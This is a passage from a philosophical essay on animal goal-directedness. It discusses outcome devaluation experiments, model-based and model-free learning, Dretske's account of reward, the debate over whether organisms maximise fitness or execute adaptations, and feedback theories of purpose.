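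- **Belief:** the act depends on the animal's knowledge that the act produces the outcome.
- **Desire:** the act depends on the animal's wanting that outcome now.

An experimenter has to vary what an animal wants and what it believes one at a time. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behaviour reveals what an animal wants only if we know what it believes, and vice versa. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food pellets may no longer want the pellets, or it may have learned that the lever is broken.

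Outcome devaluation tests for the desire, since it makes the rat want the pellets less without changing their connection with the lever. To test for the belief, the experimenter breaks that connection by delivering the same pellets just as often when the rat doesn't press. A rat that was pressing because it believed pressing produced pellets should now press less.

The method also avoids the circularity that Skinner complained of. In a devaluation test, the rat's refusal to eat the pellets in its cage is independent evidence of what it wants, and the experimenter uses that refusal to predict what the rat will do at the lever.

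### The dispute over the criteria

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to this rule in 1995. They argued that the claim that an animal has a particular belief cannot be tested on its own, because a defender can always save it by changing some other assumption. They also thought that Heyes and Dickinson paid too little attention to the animal's evolutionary history and natural environment.

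Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, accepted the first point and said that they had never relied on decisive experiments. They gave an example of how the test could mislead. Suppose rats have learned, while hungry, to do something that brings them sugar water. An experimenter makes them thirsty instead, expecting them to want the sugar water more, sees no change, and concludes that they were not acting on a desire. That conclusion would be wrong. Dickinson and a colleague had found that the switch to thirst does change what rats do, but only if they have already drunk the sugar water and eaten food pellets while thirsty, and so learned what each is worth to them in that state.

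Heyes and Dickinson worried less about overlooking beliefs and desires than about attributing them too readily. People see them even in a sunflower that turns towards the sun, so the practical difficulty is finding evidence that would make people stop.

The psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an apparatus where a food bowl retreated twice as fast as they ran towards it and came towards them when they walked away. The chicks kept running towards it. Heyes and Dickinson took this as a sign that the chicks' approach was not caused by a belief that it would get them food. Allen and Bekoff replied that the chicks had reached the food about 30 per cent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain the belief.

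In response, Heyes and Dickinson described a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food. It pecked at the signal, as pigeons do. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. Over the next 40 trials, the bird pecked until the signal no longer meant food, stopped, got food because it had stopped, and started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice. If it had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking would have given it no reason to start again.

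This is good evidence against one explanation of the pecking, and the cycle is hard to reconcile with Allen and Bekoff's suggestion. But it doesn't show that the pigeon had no beliefs or desires. The bird may well have expected food when it saw the signal, and the expectation may have made it peck the way the thought of a lemon makes a person's mouth water. Heyes and Dickinson had considered this possibility and asked how anyone could distinguish such a response from one that involved no belief. They said that until Allen and Bekoff could offer a way, such responses were not evidence of belief. That seems a reasonable rule for researchers, although an animal may have beliefs that no response of the right kind has yet revealed.

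Their answer on evolution was even better. Selection makes behaviour look sensible in the conditions an animal normally meets, whether or not the animal reasons. So experimenters learn most from unnatural conditions in which the evolved response and the sensible response differ, such as a bowl that moves away when the animal approaches.

Okasha considers the belief criterion too demanding, at least in Dickinson's 2001 version, which requires an animal to be able to learn that a reward now depends on a different action. An animal needs such knowledge to reason "if I did this, I would get that", but Okasha thinks it could act on something like a belief and something like a desire without reasoning this way. Scrub jays, for example, delay hiding their food while other birds are watching. A jay might do this because it wants to keep the food and believes the watcher is a thief, even if it would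 do badly in a test with two levers.

Okasha would instead call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible, complex and intelligent-looking that no other kind of explanation is feasible. He admits that this criterion is vaguer, and one of his own examples shows how it could mislead. *Portia*, a spider that hunts other spiders, appears to scan the ground and plan a detour, and it keeps moving towards its prey after losing sight of it. Experiments showed that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Before those experiments, a biologist using Okasha's criterion could easily have credited the spider with a plan.

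Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, prefers not to fix a definition in advance. Early chemists sorted samples of gold by colour, density and hardness, but defining gold by those properties before anyone understood atoms would have been a mistake. He may be right that the definition of a goal should wait. But researchers still have to decide which experiment to run, and the two criteria make clear what to test. It seems best to treat passing both as strong evidence of a represented goal, and failing one as evidence about that particular response.

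### Calculating what a press is worth

The stored value *V* could not explain why a rat would stop pressing before it had tasted another disgusting pellet. The two criteria suggest a different calculation, in which the rat keeps what it knows about the lever separate from what it feels about the food:

value of pressing = probability that pressing brings food × present value of the food

Suppose that nine presses in ten bring a pellet, that a pellet is worth 1, and that pressing costs the rat 0.1 in effort.

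| Situation | Pressing | Resting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pressing brings pellets | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0 | Presses |
| Illness has made the pellets worth 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0 | Stops |
| Pellets come as often without pressing | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Stops |

In the second row, the rat stops pressing the lever without further training there. It came to value the pellets less while away from the lever, and this affects its pressing because it takes the pellets' value into account when deciding whether to press.

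A rat that relied on *V* would have pressed in the same way during training, so watching the two rats would not have told us which was which. If nine presses in ten are rewarded with 1 and the tenth with 0, *V* settles at around 0.9. The rats behave differently only once the pellets lose their value, because the second rat's *V* stays the same. The test in the third row distinguishes them less clearly, because free pellets would gradually raise the second rat's stored value for resting, and it would eventually slow down too.

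Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computing and mathematics that studies how to learn from reward, call these two methods model-based and model-free. A model here is learned information about what leads to what. A model-based learner uses it to work out the consequences of each action and then evaluates them. A model-free learner stores only how well each action has turned out. With several possible outcomes *o* of an action *a*, the model-based value is a sum:

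*Q*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *v*(*o*)

*P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* given action *a*, and *v*(*o*) is what that outcome is worth now. Psychologists usually associate model-based learning with goal-directed action and model-free learning with habit, though Dolan and Dayan describe the two kinds of learning as ends of a spectrum.

The distinction also clarifies why Tolman and Honzik's rats were surprising. In the simplest model-free method, each choice point gets its value from the one after it. The first meal gives value only to the last of the fourteen choice points, the second run passes some of it to the thirteenth, and the first choice point gains nothing until the fourteenth run, whereas the rats needed only one meal. Some model-free methods credit the whole route at once, but they also credit the wrong turns the rat took. A model-based learner that already knows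 the maze only has to change one value, that of the box at the end, and can then work out every turn.

Planning, however, can take a lot of computation. Fourteen choices between left and right make 16,384 possible sequences, if none ends early in a dead end. Working backwards from the goal can greatly reduce the computation, but a learner that has travelled the same route a hundred times needs even less if it looks up a stored value. That would explain why rats hesitate less at junctions as they learn the maze, and why an action that began as goal-directed can turn into a habit.

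A model-based rat therefore has a represented goal, though nothing in the calculation requires it to feel any desire for the pellet.

### Dretske on how reward creates a goal

Even if something in the rat represents the pellet, it might not affect the rat's behaviour *because* it represents the pellet. A soprano can shatter a glass with a high note, but the meaning of the words she is singing doesn't break the glass. The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to show that the meaning of beliefs and desires does affect behaviour. His argument in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is especially relevant to the dispute with Skinner because it gives the main role to learning from reward.

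Dretske begins by distinguishing behaviour from movement. If an experimenter pushes a rat's paw down on a lever, the paw moves but the rat has not pressed the lever. The rat presses it only when something inside the rat causes the movement. Dretske takes the behaviour to be the whole process of an inner state *C* causing a movement *M*.

He then distinguishes two kinds of cause. When you flick a switch and a lamp comes on, your finger is the triggering cause. The electrician who wired the switch to the lamp is a structuring cause, the reason that flicking it turns on the lamp rather than the fan. Similarly, we can ask what made *C* occur just now, or why *C* leads to *M* rather than some other movement.

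Suppose the lever works only when a light above it is on. Some state *C* in the rat's brain occurs when the light is on and so indicates that pressing will bring food. At first *C* has no special connection with pressing, but only presses made during *C* bring food, and these rewards create a link from *C* to pressing. If *C* had not indicated that the lever was working, pressing during *C* would not have brought food and the link would not have formed. So *C* controls the movement because of what it indicated. Dretske holds that *C* has thereby acquired the function of indicating that the lever works, which makes it a simple kind of belief. Like other beliefs, it can be false, for instance when the light is on but the food has run out.

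Dretske explains desires in a similar way. The rat is also in some state *D* that makes pellets rewarding to it. Learning gives *D* some control over pressing because pressing leads to pellets. He concludes that *D* is a desire for pellets and that the rat presses to get them. On this account, a history of reward produces an inner state that is directed at a goal and helps to cause the behaviour.

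### Does only the past do the explaining?

Critics have objected that Dretske identifies the wrong cause. *C* indicated in the past that pressing would be rewarded, and this explains how *C* came to be connected with pressing. But when *C* occurs today, it moves the paw through that connection regardless of what it now indicates. If the experimenter unplugged the lever overnight, the rat still presses it when the light comes on.

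Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who also ties what a state represents to its history, accepts that an exact duplicate of a person, formed by accident, would at first have no beliefs or desires. Allen notes that such a history makes no difference to prediction. Given his physical make-up as he typed his article, he was just as likely to end his sentence with a full stop whether he had lived a normal life or had been formed by a quantum accident two seconds earlier. Similarly, an accidental duplicate of a trained rat would press the lever whenever the light came on, but on Dretske's account it would not be pressing in order to get pellets, since no pellets had ever shaped its brain.

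Dretske can reply that he set out to explain why *C* causes pressing, not why the paw went down at a particular moment. We can explain why a switch works a lamp by mentioning the electrician who wired it, even if she retired years ago. In the trained rat, the connection exists because of what *C* indicated, while in the duplicate it exists by luck. This is a fair answer to his question, but it gives the present meaning of *C* no role in moving the paw. People who believe that they act on their desires usually think that what they want now affects what they do now.

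The model-based calculation supplies part of what is missing, because it lets the outcome's present value affect the present act. When the pellets lose their value, the rat stops pressing the lever, although the link between the lever and pressing has not changed. A duplicate of the rat without its history would stop too, so the effect depends on how the brain is organised now. History may still be what makes an inner state represent pellets rather than nothing, but we can find out whether the state is there, and what happens when its value changes, without settling that question.

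New actions are also a problem for Dretske's account. A rat that takes a shortcut for the first time has never been rewarded for taking it, so past rewards cannot have connected any inner state to that route. Dretske could say that earlier learning gave each piece of the rat's knowledge its role, and that the rat put the pieces together. He would then need to explain how the pieces combine. Model-based learning offers an explanation, but the strengthening of connections does not.

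### How far this reconciles the two views

Dretske and Skinner both deny that a future pellet can cause a present lever press, and both explain the press by the results of earlier presses. A follower of Skinner could accept all of Dretske's account and still call the inner state an unnecessary link. If the animal's history determines the state and the state determines the act, we can predict the act from the history alone.

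Devaluation makes it harder to explain the rat's behaviour by past reward alone. The rat's illness is part of its history, so Skinner can cite it. But the illness followed eating in another cage, not a lever press, and the law of effect covers only how consequences change the behaviour they follow. Explaining why the illness affects pressing requires a rule that links the two episodes through the pellet, the one thing they share. A behaviourist can add such a rule, but it would describe in other words what a representation of the pellet does.

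Dretske's account does not guarantee that the rat would pass this test. Reward could connect *C* and ordinary hunger to pressing so firmly that a hungry rat would keep pressing for pellets that now disgust it. Dretske might answer that *D* must be a state that makes these particular pellets rewarding, and that a rat that presses without *D* is acting from habit. In that case we need the devaluation experiment to find out whether *D* is helping to cause the pressing. So Dretske shows how reinforcement could produce a goal, but we still need Heyes and Dickinson's criteria to tell when it has done so.

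Dretske also disagrees with Skinner about natural selection, which Skinner treated as the same kind of process as reinforcement. Some moths dive when they hear a bat, because moths that did so survived. Dretske denied that this gives the individual moth a reason for diving. Selection explains why the moths alive today are the ones with this wiring, just as a choir's entrance test explains why all its members can read music, but not how any of them learned. The philosopher Karen Neander and others reply that selection does more than filter existing traits, since preserving one small change makes it more likely that the next will build on it. If Dretske is right, only an animal's own learning can give it a goal that explains what it does, so a moth that has never learned anything about bats dives without wanting to escape.

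## Fitness as the goal: maximisers or executors of adaptations

Dretske's moth dives without wanting to escape, but many biologists would still describe it as an agent trying to maximise its fitness. Critics answer that this confuses what selection favoured with what the organism pursues. In their view, an organism acts on dispositions that raised its ancestors' fitness, such as diving at the sound of a bat, whether or not they still serve fitness.

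Both sides usually use "fitness" to mean inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own, and gives more weight to closer relatives.

### The maximising agent

The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has stated the idea of a maximising agent most exactly. Okasha quotes him describing an organism's phenotype (its observable traits) as an "instrument" that the organism uses "in pursuit of a maximand", the quantity an agent tries to make as large as possible.

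Grafen compares equations for how selection changes gene frequencies with equations for an agent choosing the best available action. He set out to prove that the two correspond under stated assumptions. If every individual does the best it can, selection doesn't change gene frequencies, and no new variant could do better. If some individuals do better than others, selection spreads the genes associated with doing better. The proofs don't require any organism to represent the quantity being maximised, so the agent in them is an analogy.

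Behavioural ecologists study how behaviour serves survival and reproduction in a given setting. Their working assumption is that selection has brought an animal's behaviour close to the best available option, and they proceed without first finding out which genes or brain mechanisms produce it. Grafen named this the phenotypic gambit because researchers risk being wrong about the mechanism in return for predictions they can test now.

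Suppose a bird feeds on berry bushes two minutes' flight apart. In each bush it finds 10 berries in the first minute, 6 in the second, 3 in the third and 1 in the fourth.

| Minutes in each bush | Berries | Minutes including the flight | Berries per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 19 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 3.3 |

The bird does best by leaving after two minutes, because a third minute would bring only 3 berries, fewer than the 4 a minute it can average by moving on. Eric Charnov proved the general version of this result, the marginal value theorem, in 1976. A behavioural ecologist can test the prediction by timing birds, without knowing how they decide when to leave.

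The bird doesn't have to do this calculation. It could leave whenever it has gone 15 seconds without finding a berry. Berries turn up about every 10 seconds in the second minute and every 20 seconds in the third, so this rule would make it leave at roughly the right time.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection should favour helping a relative at a cost to oneself. Helping should spread when

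*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings, *r* is 0.5. If a bird gives up one chick and its sister raises three more, *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This is more than the cost of 1, so selection favours helping. For a half-sister, *r* is 0.25 and *rb* is only 0.75, so selection works against it.

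We can see why by counting copies of a rare gene that makes birds help. The helper would have passed the gene to its own chick with probability one half, so giving up the chick loses 0.5 copies on average. The sister carries the gene with probability one half and, if she does, passes it to each of her chicks with probability one half. Her three extra chicks therefore add 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 copies on average.

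A bird can behave as the rule predicts without knowing anything about relatedness. If young birds of its species usually grow up among siblings, it only has to help the birds it grew up with.

### When an organism's traits pull together

Okasha bases his case for describing an organism as an agent on its unity of purpose. He compares this with how we understand people. We can say what someone is trying to achieve only if her goals are roughly consistent and her actions tend to further them.

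Organisms mostly meet the equivalent requirement because they have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their own genes. For example, when an animal makes sperm or eggs, the two copies of each gene normally have an equal chance of ending up in each one. A gene can therefore usually spread only by helping the animal or its relatives reproduce.

Some genes escape this constraint. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, one variant of the X chromosome carries genes that disrupt the production of sperm carrying a Y chromosome. Males with this variant produce far fewer working sperm, but all of them carry the X. Suppose a normal male has 100 offspring, 50 of which inherit his X, and a male with the variant has only 80, all of which inherit it. The male with the variant has 20 fewer offspring but passes on 30 more copies of his X. Okasha argues that a biologist who treated this fly as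 a single agent pursuing its own fitness would misunderstand how it makes sperm.

The ant infected with a liver fluke fails the requirement because of a parasite rather than its own genes. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any pup that hasn't inherited a copy. The gene could spread, so the killing would have an evolutionary explanation, but we could not explain it by saying that the mouse is trying to leave surviving young.

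Cosmides and Tooby, an American psychologist and an American anthropologist, draw a stronger conclusion from such conflicts in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior* (1995). They argue that an individual cannot have a single fitness interest, because different sets of its genes spread best under different conditions. Okasha can reply that organisms suppress these conflicts well enough for the description to be approximately right most of the time. That seems a good defence of treating an animal's traits as parts of one design, but it doesn't show that any thought of fitness moves the animal, and Okasha doesn't claim that it does.

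### Why selection would build specific motives

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that many of their colleagues had started to take the maximising agent literally. Evolution works by feedback, and so do some of the mechanisms in an animal's head, so it is easy to mistake one process for the other. People then conclude that because evolution tends to increase fitness, each animal must be trying to increase its own.

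Tooby and Cosmides first object that selection has no foresight. An animal receives its genes at conception, and past conditions determined which genes it could inherit. Selection in the animal's own generation affects its descendants' design, not its own. They compare explaining a species' design by measuring current selection to explaining the sediments of the Grand Canyon by measuring today's wind, which may account for the top 0.02 millimetres but not the 3,000 metres underneath.

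An animal also can't observe how an act will affect its fitness. A mother deciding whether to let her child eat an unfamiliar plant can't delay the decision until she knows how many grandchildren she will have. Even if she could, that number would depend on thousands of other decisions and a good deal of luck, so she would learn almost nothing about the plant. But she can taste at once that it is bitter, and bitter plants were often poisonous in the past. So selection could favour a dislike of bitter food much more easily than a general desire for fitness.

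Cues of this kind work only while the world keeps the structure they depend on. Tooby and Cosmides illustrate this with the Westermarck effect, in which children who live closely together in their first years later feel little sexual interest in each other. For most of human history those children were usually siblings, so the lack of interest prevented inbreeding. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together from infancy, and they too showed little sexual interest in one another as adults.

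| Cue in early childhood | Usual ancestral situation | Possible situation in a changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Raised together | Siblings, so avoidance prevents inbreeding | Unrelated, so avoidance rules out suitable partners |
| Raised apart | Unrelated, so attraction is safe | Siblings, so attraction risks inbreeding |

They generalise from this to argue that nothing could maximise fitness in every possible environment. A decision rule needs cues, but any cue that predicts a good outcome in one environment will predict a bad one in some other. A rule that had to work in all of them therefore couldn't rely on any cue, and its choices would have to be random. Learning doesn't remove the problem, because a learner also needs cues to tell success from failure.

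The argument is sound, but it rules out less than Tooby and Cosmides suggest. Behavioural ecologists do not need an animal that succeeds in every conceivable world. A person today could decide to have as many surviving grandchildren as possible, study the medical statistics and make reasonable progress, so it is possible to have fitness, or something very close to it, as a goal. The argument does explain well why selection is unlikely to have given that goal to our ancestors, who had no statistics and could not have learned in time which acts served it.

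### Executors can have goals of their own

Cosmides and Tooby call organisms "adaptation executors, and not fitness pursuers". An adaptation executor runs evolved mechanisms that served fitness in the past, without aiming at fitness itself. Unlike McFarland, who holds that animals have no goals, Tooby and Cosmides hold that people plan by representing possible futures and comparing them with what they want. They deny only that people want fitness. Selection gave us narrower goals, such as a good diet or sexual satisfaction, which usually led to fitness in the past.

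They also explain how executors can be flexible without following a rule about offspring. Behavioural ecologists had pointed out that animals adjust their behaviour to all sorts of circumstances, and the anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that a single deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, could explain this variety. One species of cleaner fish shows how a rule about size can also produce variety. These fish usually begin life as females, and a fish becomes male when it is the largest in its group. All of them can share the instruction "become male if you are the largest", although it makes different fish do different things.

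Tooby and Cosmides think that emotions work in a similar way, by preparing an animal for a situation that its ancestors often met. An animal that is both hungry and in danger needs some way of deciding which matters more. McFarland's bird, which gave up the berries when a hawk appeared, could do this with a fear that overrides hunger, without estimating how either choice would affect its fitness.

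### What can we learn by counting children?

In the 1970s and 1980s, many anthropologists studied human behaviour by testing whether people who behaved in a certain way had more children. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argued that we can learn very little about human psychology from these studies. An adaptation is a feature that selection shaped for some effect it had in the past, while a behaviour is adaptive if it promotes reproduction now. One can exist without the other. If fever evolved to fight infection, for example, the people with the highest fevers may still have the fewest children, because they are the most seriously ill.

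One claim Symons criticised was about the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Napoleon Chagnon had reported in 1988 that Yanomamö men who had killed someone had more children, on average, than other men of about the same age. The anthropologist Paul Turke took this as support for the idea that striving for a reputation for fierceness is an adaptation that appears under certain conditions. Symons pointed out that Chagnon had measured killing, not reputation. He also thought the correlation fitted almost any account of what the men wanted. For example, they might have been copying successful men, or seeking whatever their society admired. If the killers had had *fewer* children, nobody would have concluded that men don't copy the successful or seek what their society admires.

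He made a similar complaint about a study of Tibetan polyandry, in which a woman has more than one husband. John and Stamati Crook had argued that such marriages promoted fitness under conditions that included landlords, taxes and agricultural estates, none of which had existed long enough for selection to produce a response to them.

According to Symons, Turke replied that the purpose of such research had always been to understand the human mind. Following the biologist Richard Alexander, Turke proposed that consciousness evolved to let people imagine social situations and so cope with the new ones that culture keeps producing. If this is right, comparing what people do with the feasible alternatives would show how well consciousness leads them to act in ways that increase their fitness. Turke also argued that ancestral conditions are hard to know and that modern life may not differ from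 them in every way that matters. Alexander claimed only that culture follows the genes' interests more closely than people had imagined, not that it follows them exactly.

Tooby and Cosmides agreed that planning is an evolved ability, and they found field studies like Chagnon's very useful for showing how the same human mind responds to different societies. But people can plan only once they have a goal, so planning cannot explain where their goals come from. Symons added that "people behave adaptively because they have a mechanism for behaving adaptively" is true by definition and gives no information about the mechanism.

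Symons is right that counting children doesn't reveal what the parents wanted. His criticism has less force against studies that make precise predictions, like the one about the berry bushes. If birds leave at the predicted time, and stay longer when the bushes are further apart, whatever rule they use must respond to travel time or to something that varies with it. This narrows down the possible mechanisms, whereas a correlation between killing and number of children hardly does.

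### An objection from chess

Symons borrowed a comparison from Turke to ridicule Dunbar's deep rule. He said that an animal with only this rule would be like a chess program whose only instruction was "win", which would have no way to choose a move.

But chess also provides an objection to the contrast between maximising and executing. A good chess program maximises its chances of winning by executing instructions, so it would be odd to say that it executes instructions *instead of* trying to win. Similarly, the objection goes, maximising fitness is why organisms behave as they do, and executing adaptations is how they do it. On this view, anyone who makes us choose between the two has confused an ultimate explanation with a proximate one.

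The objection is correct if "maximising fitness" means only that selection shaped the animal's mechanisms for their effects on fitness, which Symons, Tooby and Cosmides accept. They object to a claim about what is inside the animal, and here the comparison with chess is weaker. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored each position by how favourable it was and searched for moves that led to better scores, so it contained an estimate of something very close to winning. A hungry animal has a state that regulates eating, but this state need not estimate how many descendants a meal will bring.

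A defender of the comparison can answer that hunger and pleasure do the same job as Deep Blue's score. Pleasure can be wrong about fitness, just as the score could be wrong about who was winning. An animal that makes such a mistake might still be maximising its *expected* fitness, based on expectations that no longer match the world.

### What each description predicts in a new environment

Describing an animal as a maximiser or as an executor usually leads to the same predictions in the conditions that shaped it. A bird that leaves a bush after 15 seconds without a berry looks just like one that works out the best time to go. Suppose we move the bird to a place where the bushes are eight minutes apart. Staying two minutes in each now yields 16 berries every ten minutes, or 1.6 a minute, while staying three yields 19 every eleven minutes, or about 1.7. A bird that maximises its intake should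 therefore stay longer than before, while one that follows the 15-second rule will leave as early as it did.

If the bird does stay longer, we know that it adjusts to travel time, perhaps by keeping track of how fast it has been finding food, but not whether it aims at fitness. To find that out, we would need a case in which more food no longer meant more offspring.

If an animal goes wrong only because its expectations are mistaken, correcting them should change what it does. People who grew up together in a kibbutz know they aren't siblings, yet according to Tooby and Cosmides they still feel little attraction to each other. Symons makes a similar point about family size. Most people in industrial societies know couples much like themselves who have many more children, but few choose to do the same. We could insist that these people unconsciously expect a small family to raise their fitness,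 but then "expect" no longer refers to anything that knowledge can change.

(Having fewer children can raise fitness if each child does much better as a result. Researchers can check this by counting grandchildren, and where it holds, small families are no evidence against the maximiser.)

The executor description has a weakness too, because it predicts very little until somebody specifies the adaptation. Symons discusses the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, to whom tobacco and cannabis were recent arrivals. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked home, all for a 12-hour supply. Heavy smokers missed chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to find wives. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that the Efe maximise fitness, but we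 could not have predicted that they would smoke just from knowing that they execute adaptations. We would also have to know which mechanisms in the brain the drugs act on, and Symons thinks researchers should study these mechanisms.

The executor description is still the better guide to behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, because it focuses on the cues and motives the animal actually has. The maximiser description is a useful shortcut where conditions have stayed the same.

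### The dispute over unconscious motives

The philosopher David Buller accused evolutionary psychologists of inconsistency, because they deny that people want fitness but credit them with unconscious desires for its components. One of his examples was a claim by the biologists Robin Baker and Mark Bellis about women who have affairs around the time of ovulation. Baker and Bellis treated a woman's desire for her lover as the conscious side of an unconscious programme for obtaining better genes than her partner's.

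Buller thought that the phrase "in order to" causes much of the confusion, because it can introduce either a motive or a function. "I went to the freezer in order to get ice cream" gives a motive, whereas "the lion killed the cubs in order to bring their mother into heat" gives a function. If we mix the two meanings, we end up saying that people want sex in order to reproduce, and then have to call the desire to reproduce unconscious because people don't report it. Buller also asked why, if people had this desire, they didn't "accidentally" forget their contraceptives more often.

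Hagen, in *Response to Buller*, agreed that the inference is a mistake and that some prominent evolutionists had made it. But he denied that it was typical of the field or essential to it. Buller had argued that a mechanism for detecting good genes could affect behaviour only if it came with a desire for good genes. Hagen replied that the mechanism detects something else. Suppose that people find symmetrical bodies attractive, and that symmetry went with good genes in the past. A woman then wants an attractive partner. She may not know that her brain is assessing symmetry, but this is unconscious only in the way that the processing behind her eyesight is. The good genes explain why the preference evolved and are not something she wants. (Researchers still dispute whether symmetry indicates good genes, but the reply doesn't depend on it.)

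Buller and Hagen disagreed more about a case that had puzzled the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson. Some young Yanomamö couples killed a newborn because a taboo forbade them to have sex until it was weaned. Buller saw no puzzle, since people who want sex for its own sake may pursue it even when it hinders reproduction. Hagen answered that parents also want to care for their children for its own sake, and that on evolutionary theory we should expect this desire to be stronger. He seems to be right that the puzzle remains, because evolutionary reasoning can suggest how strong one motive should be relative to another even if neither is a desire for fitness.

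Buller and Hagen therefore agree on the main point, that a motive's evolutionary function is not a further motive behind it. Anyone who claims that there is also an unconscious desire for good genes would need separate evidence, which could come from a test modelled on outcome devaluation. If a woman wanted a man for his genes, learning that he was infertile should make her want him less. If it made no difference, attraction to him would be enough to explain her behaviour. A defender could reply that what she learns doesn't affect the unconscious desire, but a desire that responds only to how he looks is hard to distinguish from ordinary attraction.

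## Goals without an inner picture of the outcome

A homing torpedo steers towards the sound of a ship, correcting its course if a current pushes it aside or the ship turns. It has no desires and no picture of the explosion, yet most people would say that its goal is to hit the ship. Several theories try to explain what makes such a description true, or at least useful, when the system may not represent its goal. These theories matter for the study of animals because much animal behaviour might work the same way.

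### Purpose as the correction of error

The best-known of these theories grew out of a failed wartime project, which Pickering describes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the gap between the present state and some other state.

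In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by what an outside observer can detect, and deliberately ignored the internal structure of whatever was behaving. They denied that a clock's behaviour is purposeful, although its maker had a purpose, because its orderly movement is not directed towards a final state. They considered a target-seeking torpedo purposeful in itself.

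The torpedo steers by negative feedback, in which the size of the present error controls what the system does next. Suppose it points 8 degrees to the left of the ship and each correction removes half of the error. The error shrinks to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings 12 degrees to the right, then 18 to the left, then 27 to the right, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills.

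Some purposeful movements are too fast for this kind of control. A snake striking at a frog can't correct its aim mid-strike, so any signal from the frog has to arrive before the strike begins. A cat chasing a mouse needs prediction as well as feedback, because it runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

### Nagel's tests and the marble

The philosopher Ernest Nagel characterised goal-directedness by two features of a system's behaviour, plasticity and persistence. As Tugby (2024) defines them in *The property of goal-directedness*, a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, and so keeps moving towards the outcome.

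Nagel's example was the regulation of water in human blood. After someone drinks a lot, the kidneys remove more water, and after heavy sweating they remove less. The water content therefore returns to the same level whether it has risen or fallen.

A marble in a bowl seems to pass both tests. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and if we nudge it, it rolls back. To exclude such cases, Nagel added a condition called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the response must be able to vary independently. The marble fails this condition because its position determines the force that pulls it back. The kidneys meet it because the amount of water in the blood doesn't by itself determine what they do, since diseased kidneys may respond wrongly.

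Requiring the disturbance and the response to be independent captures a real difference between the kidneys and the marble, because only the kidneys' response needs its own explanation. But if we describe the kidneys in enough physical detail, their state and the state of the blood also determine what happens next. Whether the disturbance and the response count as independent therefore depends on how much detail we include.

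### The salmon and the cat

Goals that are never reached are harder to explain. If a salmon swims up a river towards the stream where it hatched, but the stream has dried up, we would still say that the salmon was trying to get there. Feedback from the goal can't make this true, because the stream no longer exists to send any signals.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. What makes it true that the cat is after a mouse and not a bird? It doesn't seem enough to say that the cat would chase a mouse if one came out, because it would also go for a bowl of cream if someone put one down, and we don't want to conclude that it was crouching there to get cream.

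Tugby points out that the answer can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would offer it some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse. We could add that the cat would catch the mouse *if there were no obstacles*, but we would have to define an obstacle. A complete list of obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is instead anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim is trivially true, because it means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it failed to.

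Philosophers had similar difficulties when they tried to define properties like fragility by what would happen to an object if someone struck it. Many concluded that fragility is a real property that explains why a glass would break, and Tugby explores the same idea about goals. On this view, what the cat would do is evidence of its goal but doesn't define it. Biologists can still study goals much as they did before. If cats wait at holes that smell of mice and ignore holes that smell of birds, we have good evidence of what they are waiting for, even without a definition that covers every imaginable case.

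### Mayr's program and Okasha's suspicion

Mayr thought that biologists should look for the source of goal-directedness inside the organism. In 1974 he defined a teleonomic process as one that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program" (quoted in Nahas 2025, *Organisms as Agents*). He mainly meant a genetic program, shaped by natural selection, that encodes the endpoint. Because the program exists before the process begins, nothing in the future has to cause anything in the present. Feedback only makes the process more accurate.

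Mayr can explain how a salmon can seek a home stream that no longer exists, since the program guiding the salmon still exists. He also allowed for "open" programs, which an animal's experience can modify. Salmon learn the smell of their home stream before they leave it, so a salmon could have an open program for finding a smell, with experience determining which smell it seeks.

Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. He added that we can't see an organism's program, so we must recognise goals in some other way. Okasha rejects the second objection because how we recognise a goal-directed process is a different question from what makes it goal-directed. People recognised water, for example, long before they knew about molecules. He objects instead that "program" is at best a metaphor, because genes respond to conditions inside and outside the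 organism and don't work like a stored list of instructions.

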